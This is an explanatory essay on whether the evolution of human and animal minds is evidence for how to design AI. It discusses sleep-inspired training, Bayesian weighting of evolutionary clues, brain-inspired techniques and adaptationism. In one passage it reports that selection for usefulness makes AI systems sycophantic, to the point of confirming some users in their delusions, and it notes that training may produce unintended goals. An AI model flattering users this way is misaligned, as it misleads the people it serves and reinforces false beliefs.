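# When the evolution of minds is evidence for how to design AI

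## The argument and the background it needs

The argument from evolution is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should have a feature because natural selection gave that feature to human or animal minds. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives language models, the AI systems that read and write text, a "sleep" phase. During this phase, a model takes in little or no new material and moves what it has recently learned into more lasting storage. Someone defending the design could argue that since mammals, birds, fish, nematode worms and even jellyfish sleep, a machine that keeps learning should sleep too.

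Behrouz and colleagues do not argue this themselves. They credit human learning as their inspiration, and an inspiration needs no defence, since the design will succeed or fail when people try it. The argument from evolution goes further and treats the animals' sleep as a reason to expect that the machine will benefit. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection produced the trait because the trait solved a certain problem.
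2. The AI system faces that problem under similar constraints.
3. Solving the problem serves what the designers want.
4. Researchers can identify the mechanism behind the trait, and the mechanism will do the same work in an AI system.

The argument concludes that the AI system should have the trait. "Should" is meant in the engineering sense that the trait would help the designers achieve their goals, which is why the argument needs its third premise.

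Sleep illustrates what each premise requires. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on when people can hope to improve on evolved human traits, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) noted that sleep serves several poorly understood functions besides saving energy. If sleep mainly saved energy, it would be of little use to a language model. Behrouz and colleagues rely on two other functions. During deep sleep, the brain weakens connections that waking experience has strengthened, and it transfers recent memories from the hippocampus, a temporary store, to the neocortex, where they last. The second premise looks plausible for a model that keeps learning after its release, because repeated updates tend to destroy older skills, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, because people want a model's knowledge to stay current.

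The fourth premise is weaker than the shared word "sleep" suggests. A sleeping brain moves memories between two existing structures, whereas Behrouz and colleagues switch on new parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned) and train the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one knew. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice material for itself and trains on it. Their experiments on absorbing new facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and continual learning favoured the sleep stage. That evidence comes from testing the design, so its strength doesn't depend on whether animals sleep.

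Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz (2026), in *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?*, went after the second premise by taking the biology out altogether. They simulated networks of springs and trained them, by small local changes in stiffness, so that a force applied at one spring produced a chosen tension at another. Then they trained the same networks on further tasks of this kind, one after the other. For each spring they computed a number *f* between 0 and 1, the share of a load applied across the spring's ends that the spring itself carries while the rest of the network carries the remainder. A spring with *f* near 0 or near 1 can contribute little to new learning. The authors therefore measured a network's learning capacity as

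C = Σ *f*(1 − *f*),

summed over all the springs, and its specialisation P as the summed squared distance of the *f*'s from their average. As long as the network keeps its layout, the sum of the *f*'s cannot change, and it follows that C + P is constant. Whatever the network gains in specialisation it loses in capacity to learn.

The algebra doesn't settle whether training pushes the springs towards the extremes. In the simulations it did, and the networks became worse at acquiring new tasks. This can be repaired by softening the springs whose *f* is above average and stiffening the rest. Each spring's *f* can be estimated locally, from how much that spring jiggles under random internal forces. But a task in progress adds strain to this measurement, so repair during training tends to soften the springs that the task is using. When Elmeligy and colleagues separated training and repair into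 two phases, the interference went away and the networks did better at continual learning. So learning alone can create at least one need for time offline. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the derivation holds for linear networks and language models are nonlinear. The repair also takes no account of earlier tasks and may damage performance on them.

Versions of the argument have circulated in AI safety for years. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a proposal by Sarma and Hay to give a learning system "mammalian values" at the start and let it infer the details from human behaviour. They held that human values rest largely on neural circuitry common to all mammals. The review also reports an objection to copying the brain more literally, which is that an emulated human brain might behave less morally than the original person because its surroundings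 and abilities would be so different. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, calls humans "an attractive model for AI safety" because they are the only known agents with general intelligence and because they cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely and cooperate.

Much of this literature is about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to have the aims and behavior its designers intend. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the second premise an explicit condition, saying that "natural alignment" is possible if the evolution of AI turns out to be relevantly similar to human evolution.

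### Natural selection and what it produces

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so are less likely to starve. They leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents pass the advantage on to their offspring. Over many rounds, this process can turn a light-sensitive patch into something as intricate as an eye, if each round brings some improvement.

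A standard equation makes the bookkeeping visible. Take a gene with two versions, A and a, and let *p* be the share of A in the population and *q* = 1 − *p* the share of a. Write *w*₂, *w*₁ and *w*₀ for the reproductive success of animals with two copies of A, one copy and none. The share of A in the next generation is then

*p*′ = (*w*₂*p*² + *w*₁*pq*) / (*w*₂*p*² + 2*w*₁*pq* + *w*₀*q*²).

Suppose the three values are 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, and A starts at 1 per cent. It rises to about 1.05 per cent after one generation and to 99 per cent after roughly 190. The calculation uses only how common each version is and how well its bearers reproduce. Whether A makes them honest, content or kind to other species affects the result only through those numbers. This matters for the third premise because designers may want honesty for its own sake.

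The first premise requires the trait to be an adaptation, which is a trait that exists because it raised the reproductive success of its past bearers. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation but was not itself selected. The redness of blood is a by-product, because haemoglobin carries oxygen and happens to be red. Someone building an artificial circulatory system would have no reason to copy the colour.

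"Reproductive success" also needs careful definition. A monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, while a silent monkey benefits from other monkeys' calls without taking that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that selection should therefore have eliminated the callers. The usual explanation is inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives a simplified form of William Hamilton's rule, which says that altruism towards kin evolves when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the altruist, *b* the benefit to the relative and *r* how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so selection favours a call that loses the caller the equivalent of one offspring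 if it saves its siblings more than two in total. The rule explains much of animals' kindness by kinship, and no AI system is kin to its users.

The last of the biological terms is the ancestral environment, the conditions and selection pressures under which a species' traits evolved. For humans, Bostrom and Sandberg include the pressures of at least the past 200,000 years, such as hunting, gathering, courtship, parasites and hand-to-hand fighting, but not modern conditions such as speeding cars and tax forms. A trait that suited the ancestral environment may not suit the modern one. The human brain, for example, makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a heavy demand when food was scarce. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that a brain that used somewhat more energy might have been a handicap then but might be an advantage now.

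### How AI systems learn

Engineers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text from what came before, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, described this text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A model can therefore pick up human habits that no designer decided to copy, which complicates any argument about what designers ought to add.

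Engineers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, often to make it answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. *Alignment is social* describes current approaches to alignment as finding out what individual people prefer and training models to choose outputs that satisfy those preferences.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of examples. It gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, and receives a score at the end. In the simplest version, that one score is the training signal for every step.

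The rule that produces the grade is the reward function. A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. Sutskever explained the difference with chess. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with nothing before the game ends. A player who blunders away a queen on move 20 hasn't lost any reward yet. But a value function trained on earlier games might put the chance of winning at 0.6 before the blunder and 0.1 after it, so the learner can mark the move down immediately instead of waiting for checkmate on move 50. Sutskever thinks that anything a system can learn with a value function, it could also learn without one, but more slowly.

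In animals, the reward function corresponds roughly to the innate drives, such as hunger or the wish to be liked, and experience builds the value function on top of them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that evolution supplied intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company because an animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would die or fail to mate before it learned anything. The essay builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a learning part and a mostly hardwired "steering" part that determines what the learning part is rewarded for. It proposes that if researchers could find the circuits that make people want to help one another, they might design similar rewards for AI. But it cautions that this matters only if advanced AI ends up with a brain-like architecture, and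 that even a perfect understanding of human steering might not transfer to a machine far more intelligent than people.

### Two other arguments that mention evolution

One well-known argument compares training an AI system to evolution, with humans as the product. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, yet it produced people who use contraception and care about many things besides their genes. By analogy, a training process that rewards one thing may produce a system that pursues another. The conclusion is a warning about unintended goals, not a recommendation to copy any human trait. Patel wondered whether it might count as a success for alignment that emotions which evolved so long ago, in such a different environment, still steer people so strongly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the popular fear that AI will come to want control, because developers select AI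 systems for being useful and nothing in that pressure favours a drive to dominate. It also finds that this selection makes the systems sycophantic, to the point of confirming some users in their delusions, which seems to be another unintended result, though a less dramatic one.

The other argument is about feasibility. Evolution produced human intelligence out of ordinary matter, so human-level intelligence is physically possible, and engineers may hope to reach it. Patel summarized the argument as "Humans are possible, digital computers are possible", adding that one need only combine the two. This existence proof shows that something can be done, but not whether evolution's way of doing it is the best or the only one. An engineer can fully accept the argument and still build a mind without sleep, hunger or affection.

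### Where the premises can fail

Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for the opposite situation, where someone wants to alter an evolved human trait. They ask why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, people may value something other than reproduction, or people may have tools that evolution lacked. Each answer is also a reason to hesitate before copying an evolved trait into a machine. Changed conditions and new tools count against the second premise, and different aims count against the third.

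The report next covers how strong a clue an evolved trait can be, because this bears on all four premises. It then takes the premises in order: whether selection produced the trait and for what, whether an AI system faces the same constraints, whether selection favored anything designers want, and whether a mechanism still works outside the brain it evolved in. The cases after that apply the whole argument, first to forgetting and then to emotions, which Sutskever suspects are part of how evolution shaped the human value function. Next come empathy, with a training method called self-other overlap, and then parental care and the drive to dominate. The best-known proposal on these last two is Geoffrey Hinton's, reported by Fortune (2025), that companies give their models "maternal instincts".

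## What evolved minds can be evidence for, and how strong it is

A trait of human or animal minds can support four conclusions about AI. The weakest is that a system with the trait is possible. The stronger ones are that the trait is worth investigating, that it is the best solution to some problem, and that it would make a system safe. Each stronger conclusion needs additional evidence, though it is easy to slide from one to the next without it.

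Sutskever's interview has a clear example of the weakest conclusion, that a capability is possible. Patel asked how people learn so well from experience without a teacher to score them. A teenager, for instance, learns to drive in about ten hours and senses from the start how badly they are driving. Sutskever replied that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done". The Decoder (2025), which covered the interview that November, added Sutskever's clarification that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

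The proof shows that a physical object can learn in this way, but not that a computer can do so with little computation. Sutskever raised the possibility that neurons do more computing than people think. The proof also doesn't show how much of the human ability comes from learning. Sutskever thinks evolution may have supplied much of people's skill at vision, hearing and movement in advance. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he takes people's talent for learning them as a sign of a better general learning method.

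Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the brain is worth investigating because it is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. They added that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains very few that work, so a working example is a sensible place to start looking. They would also persist with a method that has disappointed engineers if it turns out to be central to the brain, because they expect further work on it to pay off.

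This is advice about how to use research time, so it depends on how long the work would take as well as how likely it is to succeed. A one-in-ten chance of success may justify a month's work but not a decade's. Hassabis and colleagues made only this limited claim, writing that biology is "a guide, not a strict requirement", because what matters in engineering is whether something works.

The brain's solution may not be the best one. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, proposed judging models of the brain by whether their behaviour and internal activity match a brain's as closely as different individuals' match each other. A machine could therefore fail the test by being better than a brain. They chose the brain as the standard because it is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, but noted that it is "not necessarily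 the ceiling".

Some biologists think evolved traits are close to the best available. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, rejected the common view that organisms are "just good enough" to survive. Vincent argued that an organism settles many trade-offs at once and cannot be best at everything. For example, a plant could connect each leaf to its stem by a separate direct route, which keeps the journeys short but takes a lot of tubing, or it could share routes, which saves tubing but lengthens the journeys. Between these extremes is a curve of best compromises, where the journeys can't get shorter without more tubing. Vincent cites experiments in which tomato plants fell on that curve. Brains may fall on such curves too, but selection would still have favoured the point that suited an animal's constraints, which differ from those of a data centre.

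Even the best solution to a problem may be dangerous. Aggression, for example, can be an excellent way to hold a territory. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Part of their case is that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give people reason to distrust those values.

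### Weighing the clue

Bayes' rule shows how far a clue should change an opinion. Let H be the hypothesis that a trait would help an AI system, and E the observation that the trait evolved. In its odds form, the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

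The numbers here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose the prior probability that a feature would help an AI system is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the features that would help occur in evolved minds, and 30 per cent of those that wouldn't. Finding the feature in evolved minds then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the probability to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The ratio is modest because selection also left animals with by-products and with solutions to problems that no machine has.

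Suppose the trait evolved several times independently, which biologists can sometimes establish by comparing family trees. It is then less likely to be an accident of one lineage. If three origins each had a ratio of 2 and were fully independent, the ratios would multiply to 8. But lineages share ancestors and body chemistry, so a combined ratio of 6 might be more reasonable. The odds that the trait is useful to the machine become 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent. That is a large change, but the trait is still more likely than not to be useless.

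The same observation has a different likelihood ratio for each conclusion it might support. If an animal has a trait, the trait is possible. But the trait might be almost as likely to evolve if it were unsafe in a machine as if it were safe. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise a 10 per cent chance that it is safe to only 11 per cent. The evidence can also be counted twice. Someone who lists candidate features by looking only at humans has already used the fact that those features evolved, so that fact cannot favour one candidate on the list over another.

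A direct experiment is usually much stronger evidence than evolved minds are. Suppose an experiment succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the trait helps and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 18. A much larger set of experiments might have a ratio of 1,000.

| What is known about the trait's evolution | Before any experiment | After one success (ratio 18) | After many (ratio 1,000) |
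|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 67% | 99.1% |
| It evolved (ratio 2) | 18% | 80% | 99.6% |
| It evolved several times (ratio 6) | 40% | 92% | 99.9% |

After one success the evolutionary clue still makes a noticeable difference. After many it makes almost none. In the limit the test screens off the clue, meaning that anyone who knows the test result T learns nothing more about H from E:

P(H | T, E) = P(H | T).

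Behrouz and colleagues measured how well a language model learns with and without a sleep stage. Given their results, the fact that jellyfish sleep is no further evidence of whether the stage helped on the tasks they tested. It could still be evidence about something they didn't measure, such as whether a sleep stage helps over years of continuous learning.

An idea suggested by evolved minds can remain plausible after experiments on it fail. Sutskever recalled that some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they were viable. Without enough computing power, an experiment will probably fail whether or not the idea is sound, so its failure has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds. The advice of Hassabis and colleagues to persist makes most sense in such cases.

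Evolutionary clues therefore matter most where direct tests are expensive or come too late. Anyone can try a new memory method on a small model. The safety of a system more capable than any yet built is harder to test, because the decisive trial would put that system in a position to do serious harm, and the damage might be irreversible. Tests on weaker systems help, but they too are indirect evidence. An evolutionary clue therefore keeps its original weight, but the lack of a better test doesn't make a clue with a ratio of 1.1 any stronger.

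### Humans as neglected evidence about alignment

In 2022, alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field was neglecting its best evidence. They recommended that researchers look at how people handle any given part of the alignment problem before inventing a solution to it.

Turner and Pope used an old exercise in the field as their example: design an AI that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible. Researchers had approached it through idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people actually care about diamonds, so there must be a true step-by-step account of how a brain comes to care about a kind of object in the outside world. No such account is guaranteed to exist for the idealised agent. They also imagined aliens arriving with computers made of protein, some of which had human values. Many alignment researchers would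 make it a top priority to find out how the aliens had done this, and people are already computers of that kind.

Unlike the argument from evolution, Turner and Pope's proposal focuses on how values form within a person's lifetime, because they expected the first generally capable AI to acquire its values by a process more like the human one than the one in the idealised agents. They thought the explanation "selection favoured it" stops people from looking for the mechanism. They claimed that aligned minds are possible and worth studying, but allowed that the human mechanism might prove too messy to use.

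One reader objected that AI will not undergo the selection pressures that gave animals empathy and parental instincts, and that it is naive to rely on such feelings in a machine. A defender replied that the same reasoning would prove aeroplanes impossible, since nobody subjected them to selection for flight. Another commenter added that the Wright brothers did not have to evolve birds again to build a flying machine.

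The reply is correct that engineers needn't repeat a trait's original cause. Selection built a learning process that gives most people some empathy, and engineers might copy the process without the selection. But the reply doesn't answer all of the objection. Without selection pressures, there is no reason to expect the trait to appear on its own or to persist under further training, so designers would have to bring about both. The aeroplane also shows only that copying can succeed once people understand the principle. Early builders could try a wing and learn the same day whether it worked, which developers of very capable AI may be unable to do with their designs.

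Another objection was that people may treat one another decently in large part because they have roughly similar amounts of power, and that they often treat animals badly. The defenders answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight led to machines that can. They added that many parents love their children despite being far more powerful than them, and that some people care deeply about animals. They also found the variation among people encouraging. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so whatever produces kindness can evidently produce more of it than the average person has.

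That inference is reasonable within the human range, but much weaker for a mind with far more power than any parent or king, because the sample includes no such mind. The critics seem right about the strength of the evidence, but their point is no reason to leave the human mechanism unstudied. One critic compared the proposal to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a wealth of energy, which is true but useful only to someone who can extract it. The reply was that people had worked hard on nuclear energy, whereas hardly anyone had tried to study humans for the sake of alignment.

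### The record of copying biology

The history of engineering might supply a better prior than an invented 10 per cent. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are among their main examples. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some responded to an edge in one place, while others pooled such signals and responded across a wider area. A convolutional network likewise applies small filters across an image and pools the results, layer after layer. Decades passed between the discovery and its wide use in machines, and Zador and colleagues suggest that a lack of people trained in both neuroscience and AI may explain the delay.

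Temporal-difference learning came from the study of animal behaviour. The learner updates its value function, V, at every step, using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where *s* is the present situation, *s*′ the next one, *r* any reward received on the way and γ a discount on the future. For the lost queen in Sutskever's chess example, with γ = 1, the error is 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to an effect called second-order conditioning. An animal learns that a bell predicts food, and then that a light predicts the bell. It comes to value the light although food never directly followed it. The equation gives the same result: when the bell follows the light, *r* is zero but V(bell) is positive, so δ is positive and the light's value rises.

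Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in monkeys fire much as δ would predict. The algorithm came first, so this finding did not inspire it. Hassabis and colleagues count such findings as a second benefit of neuroscience, because discovering a known algorithm in the brain makes that algorithm a more plausible component of general intelligence.

Replay is a third success. Engineers built a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Learning only from consecutive moments, which resemble one another, had made training unstable, so they stored past experiences and trained the network on them again later. The idea came from theories about how the hippocampus replays recent events to the neocortex, and Hassabis and colleagues compare the store to "a very primitive hippocampus".

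Other successes owe less to biology. Backpropagation, which trains nearly all neural networks, uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Psychologists and neuroscientists were among the first to see its importance, but they did not find it in the brain, and researchers still dispute whether brains do anything similar. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a mixed case. Zador and colleagues say that brain research on attention "loosely inspired" such networks, but they also complain that large language models lack the recurrent loops that brains rely on.

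Aircraft are also a mixed case. Aeroplane wings don't flap, but Wilbur Wright saw birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers used the same method to control their machine. The number of successes therefore depends on what counts as copying. In most of these cases, engineers used an abstract principle from biology without copying the biological machinery.

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, found only 12 per cent similarity between the principles that biology and technology use. They compared the two using TRIZ, a Russian system that classifies inventions by the conflict each one resolves and the principle that resolves it. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, their framework drew on 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions.

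Vincent explained the result for a general audience in *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?* Insects and their relatives sense forces in their outer shell through small holes that change shape under load. An engineer would avoid holes because they might cause cracks, and would attach a strain gauge instead, although the insect's method is more sensitive. At scales from micrometres to centimetres, technology solves about 70 per cent of problems by manipulating energy, while biology does so no more than 5 per cent of the time and relies heavily on information instead.

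It would be a mistake to use the 12 per cent as a prior, because it measures how often the two fields already use similar methods, not how often a copied method works. A low figure might mean that engineers have missed many good ideas, as Vincent believes, or that their materials and aims call for other methods. The measurement is also shaky. Vincent wrote in 2023 that he knew of no record of which patents went into TRIZ and no statistical test of its categories.

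Rich Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, observed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, gained something at first, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computation. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ..." In 1997, a computer using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

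This is evidence against copying the contents of minds, but weaker evidence against copying the way they learn. Sutton's list of ideas that survived includes convolution, which came from the cat's visual cortex. He also recommends search and learning as the methods that benefit most from growing computation, and temporal-difference learning is a learning method of this kind. So an evolved feature probably deserves a higher prior if it changes how a system learns than if it installs particular knowledge. However, Sutton's cases all come from tasks with a clear measure of success. More computation can find better ways to win at Go because the rules define winning, but nobody has an equally good definition of a safe system.

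The record is also biased towards remembered successes. Suppose researchers tried 50 ideas from the brain and 5 worked. A later survey would naturally describe the 5, and its readers might think that nearly all such ideas work, when only 10 per cent did. Hassabis, Zador and their colleagues were arguing for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, so they had little reason to collect failures. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) also argue for closer ties in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, but they describe the two fields as only loosely connected during the past few years of rapid progress in both.

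Hassabis and colleagues note that AI researchers sometimes borrow from neuroscience without acknowledging it, which hides successes and creates some bias the other way. A fair estimate would need a list of attempts drawn up before their results were known, along with the success rate of ideas from elsewhere. If 10 per cent of brain-inspired ideas worked and 5 per cent of the others did, a biological origin would double an idea's chances. If both rates were 10 per cent, the origin would not be evidence for the idea. No such list seems to exist, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is a guess. There is even less evidence about safety, because the successes in this record are all gains in ability, such as seeing, learning or flying.

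## Whether the trait was selected, and for what

The first premise, that selection produced the trait because it solved a certain problem, fails for many traits of living things.

Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, give the umbilical cord as an example of an adaptation, since it feeds the unborn child. The belly button is a by-product of the cord and does not help people catch food or avoid snakes. Every human has a belly button, so a trait can be universal without being an adaptation.

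Which useful mutations a species ends up with is also partly a matter of chance. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, point out that a new mutation with a small reproductive advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of spreading through a population. If the advantage is 1 per cent, the mutation disappears about 98 times in 100. On windy, rocky coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always has a thick, white, squat shell, which suits the conditions. But it has two ways of growing a white shell, two of thickening it and three of making it squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. The thick shell is an adaptation, but it is an accident that snails on different islands grow it in different ways.

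Selection can also favour a trait only while it is rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Some male bluegill sunfish grow large, build nests and guard the young. Others stay small and dart into those nests to fertilise eggs. If every male did this, none would build the nests that the strategy depends on.

### Sociopathy as a strategy that pays while rare

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, proposed that selection maintains sociopathy in a similar way. Sociopaths feel little or no love, guilt or empathy, but have no intellectual handicap. Mealey argued that these emotions make cooperation rewarding for most people even when cheating would bring a quick gain, and that cooperating earns them a reputation that attracts partners. Someone who fakes the signs of trustworthiness can exploit people who cooperate. As cheats become more common, people grow warier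 and cheats meet one another more often, so cheats gain less.

An invented example shows how this could keep the trait rare. Let *x* be the share of cheats in a population. Suppose cooperators have an average reproductive success of 1 − 0.5*x* and cheats have 1.1 − 3*x*. Cheats do better than cooperators when *x* is below 0.04 and worse when it is above, so the population settles at 4 per cent cheats. Both types then average 0.98, whereas cooperators would average 1 without cheats. Selection can therefore preserve a trait that leaves the whole population worse off.

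Mealey estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women are sociopaths. She distinguished two forms. Primary sociopathy is largely genetic and should occur at a low, steady rate in every culture. Secondary sociopathy develops when people with a milder predisposition grow up in bad conditions, so its rate should vary with those conditions.

The evidence is mixed. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, report that genetic differences account for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in psychopathy, a term that overlaps with sociopathy, and that psychopathic people are good at deceiving others. But psychopathic traits vary across the whole population with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else, which fits poorly with a theory of two distinct strategies. Biologists have found fixed cheating types in insects and fish, but little evidence of them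 in highly social species. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* offers another interpretation, in which psychopathic actions are rare but ordinary people sometimes perform them.

*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* found that people with more psychopathic traits had more children. Most earlier studies found the same, but some found no link. Even a firm link would show only that the traits help people reproduce today, not that they were selected for in the past. Crusio (2004), in a reply also titled *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

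If Mealey is right, sociopathy satisfies the first premise, since selection favoured it because it solved the problem of how to exploit other people's trust. It would still be a terrible trait to build into a machine. A developer may also run millions of copies of one model, and a trait that helps only while it is rare would then lose its advantage.

### Adaptive stories and how to test them

Gould and Lewontin mainly complained that biologists invented functions for traits too freely. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. This design unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces, which they call spandrels. Artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

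One of Gould and Lewontin's examples from biology is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. In the first trial, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their mates. In the later trials, they attacked the dummy less and hardly attacked their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had recognised the dummy from the first trial. Barash could have checked this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

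Another team then repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in this species and said both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Neither result supports an explanation that can be adjusted to fit either one. People who want to give an AI system a human trait are also tempted to adjust their explanation of why the trait evolved, and they have an added incentive to pick a function that the system would need.

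Optimality models are a good answer to this criticism because they make predictions that can fail. The modeller assumes a problem and a set of constraints, calculates which trait would leave the most descendants, and compares the answer with real animals. William Hamilton did this in 1967 for parasitic wasps whose young mate where they hatch. If *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, the best share of sons for each mother is

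(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

This gives 25 per cent sons for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten. For a lone mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, because extra sons would only compete with their brothers. Many such wasps do produce a larger share of sons when more mothers are present, as predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, however, showing that a trait is optimal also requires that the numbers match and that individuals do not differ in how well they fit the prediction.

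The biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended such models as a way to test whether researchers have understood the problem and its constraints. On this view, when a prediction fails, the modeller has probably left something out. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), Maynard Smith denied that the method requires nature to find the optimum, but accepted that it would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. The defence answers the charge that such models are mere storytelling, provided that the modeller eventually abandons a model when revisions keep failing.

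Godfrey-Smith separates three views that people often run together in this debate:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and the constraints on it so few, that selection alone can largely explain and predict how organisms turn out.
- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is biology's central question and that selection is the answer, even if selection explains little else.
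- Methodological adaptationism is the advice to begin research by looking for adaptation and good design.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. The argument from evolution needs empirical adaptationism to be true only of the trait in question, meaning that selection produced that trait. Methodological adaptationism doesn't establish this, because a biologist may look for a function in every case and often find none. Explanatory adaptationism helps with a trait as intricate as the eye, because selection is the only known natural process that produces such design, but it helps much less with a mood or a habit. A strong form of empirical adaptationism would make it likely that selection produced almost any given trait, but that form is disputed, so anyone using the argument has to make the case for each trait separately.

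### What counts as evidence

A close fit between a complex trait and a function is one kind of evidence that the trait was selected for that function. Buss and colleagues list complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality as the signs of an adaptation. They treat the claim that a trait is an adaptation as a judgement that its many well-fitting features are very unlikely to have come about by chance or as a side effect.

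A trait that uses a lot of energy is also likely to have brought some benefit, because selection tends to reduce organs that use energy without helping the animal. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, have repeatedly lost their eyes. Bostrom and Sandberg note that bats have relatively small brains if they hunt in uncluttered surroundings, where they need less cognitive ability. The human brain's heavy use of energy therefore suggests that it brought some benefit. But this is evidence about the brain as a whole. A particular habit of thought may use almost no extra energy, so it could easily be a by-product.

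Comparisons between species can distinguish between rival explanations of a trait. In many primates the males are larger than the females, either because males fight over mates or because the sexes eat different foods. Godfrey-Smith describes a comparison across primates that favoured the fighting explanation. Such studies have to count how many times a trait evolved independently, because ten related species may all have inherited it from one ancestor.

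Experiments that remove or alter a trait can show what it does now. Malte Andersson shortened the long tails of some male widowbirds in Kenya and lengthened those of others, and the males with lengthened tails attracted the most new mates. But a trait may have evolved for one reason and later proved useful for another, so testing its origin means recreating the original conditions (Losos 2011, *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*). John Endler came close to this with Trinidadian guppies, which are duller where predators hunt them. He moved some upstream to pools without predators, and their descendants quickly evolved brighter colours. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on the origins of human guilt.

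### Eyes and intelligence that evolved more than once

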